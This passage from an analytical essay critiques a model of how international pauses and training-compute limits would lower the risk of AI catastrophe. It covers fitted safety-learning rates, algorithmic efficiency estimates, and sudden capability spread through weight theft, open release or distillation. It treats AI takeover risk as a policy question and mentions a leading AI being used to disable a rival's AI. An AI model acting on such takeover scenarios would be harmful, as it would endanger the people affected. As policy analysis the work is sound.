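In the model this sprint is harmless, though many people would consider it the most dangerous part of the plan. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast, and sprinting even lowers the risk slightly because the developer spends fewer months with each dangerous system. A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), works out the extreme case in which nobody learns anything from safety research. A single developer who pauses for a year at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7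 points, purely by going faster afterwards.

I doubt that this part of the result would hold in reality. A company that compresses 18 months of progress into four months has less time to notice that something is wrong, and Gan accepts that a faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. In that case the 2.3% should be higher, although nobody knows by how much. An agreement that also limited the speed of the restart would avoid the problem, and Plan A's shared ceiling on capability is one way to limit it.

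### When the first arrival doesn't end the danger

The low figures depend even more on the baseline's assumption that both countries' hazards stop as soon as either country reaches the end of the takeoff period. Gan suggests this could happen through a defensive intervention, in which the country that finishes first uses its AI to make the other country's AI safe or to shut it down. The alternative assumption is that each country remains dangerous until it has finished its own takeoff.

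Under that alternative, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%. This is still 20 points lower than the 99% risk in the race, and the agreement removes roughly two-thirds of the cumulative hazard. The remaining risk is large because the follower still has to go through the most dangerous months with much less safety knowledge. A 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% risk, 15 points higher than under the mutual pause.

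Neither assumption seems right to me for a treaty that works. The baseline requires the winner to gain control very quickly over what happens in a rival country, which could start a war. The alternative assumes that the follower carries on as carelessly as before, even though it has spent two years under inspection and can see how the leader managed. A treaty that stayed in force after the pause would probably give a result between 7% and 79%.

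Shared safety research would lower the risk without a longer pause. If the leader pauses alone and both countries must finish, the risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47% if the follower instead adds half of the leader's safety progress to its own. Negotiators choosing between a longer pause and a clause on sharing safety methods might do better with the clause, at least if they expect both countries to continue developing AI afterwards.

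The model also excludes any risk after the takeoff period ends. Gan justifies this by assuming that AI at the level of top experts, if people still control it, can help align its successors. MIRI's researchers worry mainly about the superintelligence that comes next. If they are right, much of the danger comes after the takeoff period, and the 2.3% doesn't include it.

### A slower takeoff and a lower starting risk

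With a takeoff period of 36 months, a 36-month pause leaves a risk of 10.3%. Slower progress makes the pause less effective because Gan keeps the leader's full-speed risk at 75% even though the leader's researchers now have twice as long to learn. This implies that the systems themselves are more dangerous. The follower accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points because it learns slowly. If the agreement made the follower match the leader's safety research, the risk would be 1.5%.

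Gan treats 36 months as a slow case. In the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch of the takeoff, the medians run from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasters also give a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk, so no pause can lower the risk by more than 28 points. The other baseline results follow from the formula because every hazard shrinks in the same proportion. A one-year pause leaves a risk of about 7% if the leader acts alone and about 6% if both countries take part. A two-year mutual pause leaves about 1.4%. Compared with the leader's own best effort, the agreement lowers the risk by less than one point if the pause lasts one year and by between five and six points if it lasts two.

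A starting risk of 25% is higher than some other estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, but that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10% for catastrophe. If the full-speed risk is 10%, the risk in the model's race scenario is about 12%.

### How much of the answer went in at the start

The 75% and the 40% are both scenario judgments from the AI Futures Project's example of American regulation. Gan chose the rate of safety learning that would make a one-year pause lower the probability from 75% to 40%, so the earlier calculation had to produce exactly 40%.

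The fitted rate of 0.086 a month is essentially the AI Futures Project's two risk estimates, 75% and 40%, in different units. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk to 0.511. The natural logarithm of their ratio is almost exactly 1, which spread over 12 months gives 0.083 a month. The remaining 0.003 offsets the hazard during the pause. When *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another of Gan's papers, doubles the length of the takeoff period, the fitted rate hardly changes, falling from 0.086 to 0.084.

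The result depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's judgment. If it had said that regulation would lower the risk to 60%, which is no less reasonable, the fitted rate would be about 0.037 a month. In Gan's version with a single developer, a one-year pause with the freed computing power used for safety would then leave a risk of about 43%, compared with 15% at the original rate.

The fitted rate may also be too high, because the 40% was a judgment about capping each company's risk, not about a pause. AI Futures Project expects such a cap to do more than slow companies down. For example, it would push them towards safer but more expensive designs and make them withdraw a model that misbehaves. Gan attributes the whole reduction to a year of ordinary safety research. If safer designs would account for a third of it, the extra time alone would reduce the risk by less than Gan assumes.

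There are signs of this mismatch in the model itself. When Gan simulates a cap on monthly risk directly, the leader's own risk falls only from 75% to 65%, well above the 40% that the AI Futures Project expected from a cap. The project may have been too optimistic about caps, or the model may leave out most of what makes them useful. Either way, the two numbers that set the learning rate don't fit well with the rest of the model. Gan's other papers can't settle the matter because they use the same takeoff model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, applies it to a race between companies.

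The model adds only an extrapolation from one year to several to its inputs. The extrapolation relies on the factor e^(−S), which has no floor above zero. In the model, each extra year of research cuts the remaining hazard by a similar proportion, however little is left. Real safety research could run into a problem that nobody can solve, and Nate Soares of MIRI expects that it will.

Even a small chance of that matters a great deal for long pauses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that safety research achieves nothing and the risk stays at 80% whatever the countries do. The risk after a 36-month pause is then:

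0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 80% = 10.1%

Four-fifths of the remaining risk now comes from the one case in ten where research fails, so making the pause longer would hardly reduce it. For a 12-month pause, the same adjustment only raises the risk from 27% to about 32%. The long-pause results, the ones that favour an agreement, are the most sensitive to doubts about research.

### When is another month worth it?

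Damon Binder's simpler 2021 model leaves out the takeoff period. In it, humanity decides when to launch a superintelligence, and the launch either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. Waiting makes success more likely, but each year of waiting also exposes people to background hazards, such as war or engineered diseases. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises the resulting rule, which is to launch when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the rate of background hazard.

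Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. At a launch risk of 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, so waiting is clearly worth it. At a launch risk of 1%, another year adds only 0.1 percentage points to a 99% chance of success, which roughly equals the background hazard, so it's time to launch.

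Gan derives a similar rule for a short pause:

**value of a month = m × A − w**

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from keeping the present system in use during the pause. At the start of the takeoff period, a month's pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, of cumulative hazard. The saving shrinks as development continues, because less hazard remains ahead and the system in use becomes more dangerous. From about month 16 of a full-speed takeoff, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more hazard than it removes.

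The two models differ mainly in where the danger of waiting comes from, which is outside AI in Binder's model and AI that people already use in Gan's. Adding Binder's background danger to Gan's model would change little, since 0.1% a year is less than 0.01% a month. It would matter more for a halt lasting many decades, especially if dangers other than AI grew during the halt.

Bostrom's calculation aims to maximise the expected lifespan of people alive today, not to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but it shows how the value of a delay depends on the rate of safety progress. Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it's very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. The longest worthwhile delays occur when progress is fairly slow but steady. So anyone who argues for a long agreement because alignment is hard must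 also believe that people can make progress on it.

The rule about early months makes Gan's results hard to apply to Plan A. Gan's mutual pause begins at the start of the takeoff period, when AI has just automated coding. Plan A's five-year pause begins when AI has reached the level of top human experts, which is where Gan's takeoff period ends, so the 2.3% is for a different kind of pause. On the full-speed path, merely having such a system in use carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, which means roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe over a month with no further safety progress. Plan A would reach that level slowly and with far more safety work done, so its risk would be much lower.

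AI Futures Project wants the extra time to come late because smarter AI can do more of the safety research. Gan tests this with a one-year pause by a single developer. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and all its results stay useful, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete as AI gets more capable, the best time moves to month 9, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%. In these tests, therefore, when the developer pauses matters less than whether old safety methods still work on new systems.

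### Does added time make AI safer?

According to Gan, writing in the autumn of 2026, nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. The best recent argument that it removes a lot comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Gan reports that Amodei argued in September 2026 that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing down could give researchers a year or two for alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside AI systems. Amodei is well placed to know how his own researchers work. But we can't tell how much risk research removes from how much of it gets done, and the systems that need safeguards have become more capable over the same years.

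A useful measurement would have to show how much less often a model does something dangerous after researchers apply another year's worth of safety methods to it. Researchers would also have to apply the same methods to a much stronger model, because an agreement provides time now to reduce danger later. In Gan's single-developer test, a one-year pause lowers the risk by 60 points if all early knowledge carries over to later systems and by 44 points if half of it does. Amodei's point about productivity matters less for such a pause, since tripling productivity by the end of the takeoff period, with everything carrying over, leaves the benefit at about 60 points.

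Even with good measurements, someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety and capability work, which regulators would find very hard to separate. During a pause, strict rules would stop some useful safety work, while loose ones would let capability work continue under the label of safety research.

Still, the case for extra time doesn't depend on one exact rate. Gan tried ten versions of the safety technology, in which research was more or less productive, knowledge faded, safety work also advanced capability, or danger continued after the takeoff period. A one-year pause with safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe in all of them, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. Gan chose the versions and kept the full-speed risk at 75%, so the range is no substitute for data. It does suggest that, in this model,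 how much the pause helps is much less certain than whether it helps, as long as research accomplishes something.

An agreement may be most valuable if safety research turns out to be slow. Gan calculates what it would take to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month throughout the takeoff period. Without any protection, the final system's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted rate, and with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months. A leader acting alone has 30 months, the 18 it would take anyway plus the 12 before the follower catches up. It therefore cannot keep the hazard below the limit if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

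An agreement with a three-year pause would extend the developer's total time to 54 months, and the same calculation then gives a minimum of 32% of the assumed productivity. With a five-year pause, as in Plan A, the minimum is 22%. The real minimums would be higher, because a developer can't devote everything to safety and also finish building the system. But the additional years could still give the developer a chance of success even if researchers learn at a third or a quarter of the speed that the AI Futures Project's numbers imply.

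## How long would a limit on training compute hold capability back?

In Gan's model, a mutual pause stops both countries' AI from becoming more capable for as long as it lasts. A treaty that limits only training compute wouldn't do that, because algorithmic progress weakens the limit as researchers find better methods and data. Depending on how fast that progress is, the limit in MIRI's treaty could hold AI back for about a year and a half to ten years.

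Effective compute is a measure of what the better methods are worth:

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Efficiency is 1 for the methods in use when the treaty starts, and 3 once developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Suppose that efficiency triples every year. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is then worth 3 × 10^24 after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. It matches a run of 10^26 FLOP with the original methods when 3^t = 100:

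t = ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

The limit still slows development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a limit and threefold with one. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, developers at the limit would progress at about 40% of the usual speed (ln 3 / ln 15).

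### How fast is efficiency improving?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, counting the further training that companies do after the main run, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho gave these figures in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At tenfold a year, the 4.2 years would fall to two.

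MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) gives still higher figures. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how fast the minimum compute needed for each level of capability fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

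These estimates are based on few models and vary with the method of analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold from three approaches. A single comparison can be badly misleading, as an example from Epoch AI shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly improvement over a year gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

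Controlled experiments give much lower rates. The newest, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Efficiency there improved about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, and about 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data.

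| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a 10^24 FLOP run to match an original 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small experiments | 1.57× | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach, small models with better data | 2.2× | 5.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 1.5 years |

The ten-year estimate is probably too high. The experiments behind it used at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what the treaty permits. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores. That method has produced much of the progress of the last two years.

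MIRI's figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures how fast developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. If everyone obeyed the treaty, nobody could train a larger model to learn from. Distillation would help developers get back to the level of the best existing models but wouldn't take them much further, so the limit might weaken quickly at first and more slowly after that.

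### Would the limit slow algorithmic progress too?

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. The changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

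Gundlach and colleagues think two changes explain most of the gap because they improve efficiency more at larger scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 88% of the gain they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

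If this is right, the historical rate overstates how fast a fixed limit would weaken. A method whose advantage grows with scale looks better every year while companies keep building larger models. Once training is limited to 10^24 FLOP, that advantage stops growing, and only new methods or better data can produce further gains. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

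The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI also points out that capability improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

A limit could also make new methods harder to discover, but Peter Barnett of MIRI doubts that this effect would be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimates the compute that the original experiments required. Researchers could have developed about half of them with at most eight H100 chips, or with at most the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, little enough that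 its inventors would not have had to report the work under MIRI's treaty, provided the research itself were legal.

Barnett counts only the experiments in the original papers, not the failed attempts or the later tests on larger models. Those later tests may be harder to do without compute than the original experiments. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past work found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's finding if researchers can invent a method with little compute but can't tell how valuable it is until they try it at scale.

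The effect may also grow. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that it would reach about 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued. But MIRI's treaty limits the size of each training run, not the number of runs, so a company could still do thousands of small experiments. If the limit halved the speed of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, every time in the table would double, but nobody has the evidence to say whether half is a reasonable guess.

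### Gains outside the main training run

Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, use extra computation each time someone asks a question. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. At the threefold annual rate, that equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Other techniques for improving a finished model have each produced gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model.

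MIRI's treaty partly addresses this by banning further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so developers would have many models to build on. But the 10^23 limit, like the main one, weakens as methods improve.

Computation used to run AI is harder to restrict than computation used to train it, because the treaty deliberately lets people keep using existing AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that reaching dangerous capability by running existing AI with more computation might take so many chips that only large, already monitored clusters could do it. If a few chips were enough, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

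### Lower thresholds and limits on research

A low limit gives governments some time before better algorithms make models trained under it unsafe. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. Each further tenfold reduction would add about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or one year if it rises tenfold. But a low limit also bars companies from training models like those people already use.

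Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve. To keep capability constant while efficiency triples every year, they would have to reduce the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years, which is below the treaty's original threshold for monitoring. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink, from 16 H100 chips to one in two and a half years, or in about 14 months if efficiency grew tenfold every year. After that, inspectors would need to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

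The head of the treaty's technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting reduction.

Someone also has to set the new limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that lowers the limit when a model reaches a given test score with less compute than any earlier model. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Another reason for a margin is that the panel could respond only after the more efficient model exists.

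Limits on research would address the cause directly. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI's treaty would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban better AI chips and methods for spreading a large training run across many small sites. Research on specialised uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would check the code and data before a run began.

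A ban on algorithmic research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so interviews and employment records might reveal a large secret programme. But small experiments need no approval, researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and Barnett expects some governments to keep inspectors out of classified programmes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments seldom try to monitor algorithmic research because of political and practical difficulties.

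Improvements in training data would be especially awkward to restrict. In experiments published by Dwarkesh Podcast, better data made training 12 times as efficient over six years, compared with 3.7 times for improvements to the models. MIRI's treaty includes the selection and generation of data among the methods it may restrict, but it would be hard to write a rule that stops people from choosing better text for a general model while letting them do it for a medical one.

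AI systems could also do some of the research themselves. Ryan Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many past data improvements look like things automated researchers could find just by testing them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because it wasn't obvious that the models available in August 2025 could speed up AI research much. Developers have released far more capable models since then, so a treaty signed now might also have to monitor what those models do, since interviews with human researchers would reveal little about work that AI had done.

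Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite a 1946 American law that makes certain nuclear information secret by default, even when private researchers produce it. The law shows that a government can claim such powers, but not that they would work in a field where private companies around the world already have most of the knowledge.

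### What this does to the estimated reduction in risk

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute "will not pause AI development", even if it is lower than what companies commonly use. Finke proposes that governments raise the limit in steps once they meet agreed conditions. But capability would already be rising under a constant limit, so governments that wanted to hold capability level would have to lower the limit or stop the research that raises it.

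A simplified version of Gan's calculation, using illustrative assumptions, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model trained with a hundred times the treaty's limit carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that companies would train one immediately without the treaty. Suppose also that the treaty lasts ten years, and that safety research continues until developers can build an equally capable model, either within the limit or after the treaty ends. At Gan's rate of learning, each year of research reduces the cumulative hazard to 36% of its level a year earlier. At a third of that rate, each year reduces it to 71%.

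| What happens under the limit | Years of safety research | Risk at Gan's learning rate | Risk at a third of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability stays frozen | 10 | below 0.1% | 4% |
| Efficiency triples each year | 4.2 | 2% | 28% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 2 | 16% | 50% |

If safety research is slow, the treaty lowers the risk by 71 percentage points when capability stays frozen, but by only 47 points when efficiency triples each year and 25 when it rises tenfold each year. An analyst who treats a compute limit as a complete halt could overstate its effect nearly threefold. This error matters much less if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, because even two years is then enough to remove most of the risk.

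Slower algorithmic progress would recover some of the loss. In the worst case in the table, halving the speed of that progress would give researchers four years instead of two and reduce the risk from 50% to about 30%. The calculation is the same whether the slowdown comes from a research ban or a shortage of compute for experiments.

Plan A avoids part of the problem because it sets a shared ceiling on capability itself. Inside inspected data centres, better algorithms would let developers train a permitted model with less compute, but not train a stronger one. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Plan A's inspectors would therefore have to test models repeatedly during training and stop training before a model exceeded the ceiling. Better algorithms would also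 make any chips outside the inspected data centres more useful every year.

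## What happens to the estimate if capability spreads in sudden jumps?

A country that stops developing frontier AI can still lose its lead because others learn from what it has already built. They read its published research, train on its models' answers, download models that its companies release, and sometimes steal its work. In Gan's model, this spread of capability, called diffusion, is steady, but in reality some of it could happen all at once. If such a jump happened every five years on average and undid everything a three-year pause had achieved, the risk after the pause would be about 37%, compared with 2.3% in Gan's baseline. A less pessimistic version of the same calculation gives about 21%.

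### Steady diffusion

In the model, the follower's progress each month has two parts:

**follower's progress = own research + δ × gap**

The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower, and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. If δ is 10%, a follower 100 units behind gains 10 units a month from diffusion, one 20 units behind gains 2, and one that has caught up gains none.

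Suppose that the leader stops. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Here G₀ is the gap when the leader stops. The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The fraction δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan calls it u, so the catch-up time is:

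T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

Gan's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which puts China four to eight months behind the United States. The simple formula produces that lag and catch-up time only if u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month.

Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because diffusion weakens as the gap shrinks. If the gap starts at 100 units, the follower at first closes 16.6 units a month, 13.2 through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But after six months it is still 31 units behind and closing only 7.5 a month. Its pace keeps falling, so the rest takes another six months.

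Gan's full model also includes growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. In that model, the fitted δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured either one. Diffusion's share is sensitive to those estimates. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula puts it at 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if the lag is eight.

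Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time in the full model from 12 months to 14.9. The catch-up time less than doubles because the follower covers the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. If a leader pausing alone still restarts after 12 months, slower diffusion lowers the global risk by 4.4 percentage points. If the leader uses the added time to pause for 15.2 months, the total reduction is 11.2 points, from 29% to 18%.

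By comparison, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls might do, adds only 1.3 months and lowers the risk by 4.8 points. This shows how much a leader's ability to pause depends on others not copying its work. It isn't a complete case for spending on security instead of export controls, because Gan leaves out the cost and feasibility of both.

Those results apply to a leader that pauses alone. If both countries keep to a pause, neither gains on the other, and diffusion matters mainly for parties the agreement doesn't bind, such as a third country or a company operating from one.

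### Four ways for capability to jump

A diffusion jump is a single event that gives a trailing actor most of the leader's capability at once. In the simple formula, an event that closes half the gap shortens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. This reduction is fairly small because diffusion would have closed that half quickly anyway. An event that closes 90% of the gap shortens the catch-up time to 2.5 months.

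The most direct way for capability to spread suddenly is for someone to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it. AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against another government's spies, and that if these companies race to superhuman AI, China might have it immediately after they do. A thief could also gain more than public comparisons of models suggest, because companies keep some of their strongest models private.

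An agreement on training would limit how much a thief could gain by stealing model weights, since there would be no stronger models to take, but it wouldn't make existing weights harder to steal. It would also give companies time to improve their security before anyone built stronger models.

Releasing a model publicly has a similar effect to theft, except that the company intends it and everyone gets the model. MIRI's treaty would ban training new models above the limit, so nobody could release such a model. But a limit on training alone would still let a company publish the weights of an existing model. Nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them, so negotiators would need a separate rule on release.

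Such a rule would meet resistance. In July 2026 the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on open-weight models, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, then signed a letter against regulating open models. Developers have still become more cautious for their own reasons. They now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed after years of open releases.

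A limit on chips may do more about public releases than a limit on training. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a setup listed by Mozilla runs it on at least 64 AI chips. MIRI's treaty would allow 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A group with fewer chips could use a smaller model, but the best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the leader on Mozilla's scale.

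Copying a model's outputs on a large scale is usually gradual, and Gan's δ already includes it. It becomes a jump if a developer collects many answers from a much stronger model before that model's owner notices. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly copying American models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude but thinks this explains only a fraction of its quality.

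An agreement on training would make large-scale copying rarer, because the copier still has to do a training run and MIRI's treaty would forbid the larger ones. Smaller runs would continue, because companies could still sell access to their models. But copying alone is unlikely to take anyone past the level where the leader stopped.

A discovery that greatly reduces the compute needed for training could spread capability suddenly, and a limit on training compute would do little to prevent it. Gradual efficiency gains already weaken such a limit, and this discovery would have the same effect all at once. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a method that cut the compute needed for training to a tenth would make the follower's own research about 3.2 times as fast. If only the follower had the method, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of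 about six months instead of 12.

The nearest example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced the first such model, o1. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes DeepSeek as having a comparatively small budget and reportedly 100 to 150 engineers. It reports an early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1, so DeepSeek caught up quickly but didn't overtake OpenAI.

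A compute limit might even encourage such discoveries. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that many open-weight developers train their models to run efficiently, partly because American restrictions limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would make breakthroughs rarer, but inspectors could hardly rule them out.

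A country could also acquire chips suddenly. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that is well behind, then gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke would let parties withdraw at four months' notice. This would protect their lead, but one outsider's purchase could then end the pause for everyone.

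### How much could jumps raise the risk?

Nobody knows how often jumps would happen during a pause, so the rate in this illustration is invented. Suppose that they come at random, once in five years on average, and that the pause lasts 36 months. The expected number of jumps is 36/60, or 0.6, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−0.6) = 45%

Without a jump, the risk after the pause is 2.3%. Assume that a jump starts a race immediately and returns the risk to 80%, as if the pause had never happened. The average risk is then:

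0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 2.3% = 37%

Compared with a race, the agreement lowers the risk by 43 points in this calculation, instead of almost 78.

The 37% is a pessimistic bound because it assumes that a jump erases what safety researchers have learned. In fact, if the jump came in month 30, developers would enter the race with two and a half years of additional safety research. The assumption even makes a longer pause look harmful. At the same jump rate, the average risk would be 31% with a 24-month pause and 37% with a 36-month pause, because the expected loss of earlier gains to a jump in the third year would exceed what that year added.

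A fairer calculation counts each full year of research completed before the jump and uses the risks from Gan's results for 12- and 24-month pauses.

| When the first jump happens | Chance | Risk if a jump undoes everything | Risk if completed years of research count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18% | 80% | 80% |
| Second year | 15% | 80% | 27% |
| Third year | 12% | 80% | 7% |
| Not during the pause | 55% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
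| **Average** | | **37%** | **21%** |

More than two-thirds of the 21% risk comes from jumps in the first year, before researchers have had time to learn much. Extending the pause from 24 to 36 months now lowers the risk again, from 23% to 21%, but only by about half as much as it would without jumps.

Even the 21% could be too low, because Gan's figures for shorter pauses assume that the follower restarts six months behind the leader. After a large jump the two would be nearly level, so the follower, which learns about safety more slowly, would reach dangerous capability sooner.

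However, a follower that catches up with the leader can still lose. In Gan's baseline, a follower that keeps developing while the leader waits for 36 months overtakes it, but the leader still finishes first after restarting. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. A jump to the leader's level would therefore be less dangerous than a breakthrough that also made the follower's own research much faster.

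The jump rate matters a great deal in both versions.

| Average time between jumps | Chance of at least one in 36 months | Risk if a jump undoes everything | Risk if completed years of research count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| 5 years | 45% | 37% | 21% |
| 10 years | 26% | 22% | 12% |
| 20 years | 14% | 13% | 7% |

If jumps come once in ten years instead of once in five, the risk falls by 8 percentage points in the fairer version and 15 in the pessimistic one. Negotiators who expect jumps would therefore reduce the risk more with better security and a rule on releasing weights than with a fourth year of pause, which lowers the risk by less than one point in Gan's model.

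Jumps also raise the risk under the alternatives to an agreement. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the chance of a jump during that year is 18% at the once-in-five-years rate. If a jump again means an 80% risk, the average risk rises from 29% to 38%. The three-year agreement carries about the same risk in the pessimistic version, so its advantage over a pause by one country almost disappears. In the fairer version, the agreement's risk is still about 18 points lower.

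### Less to copy and less to steal

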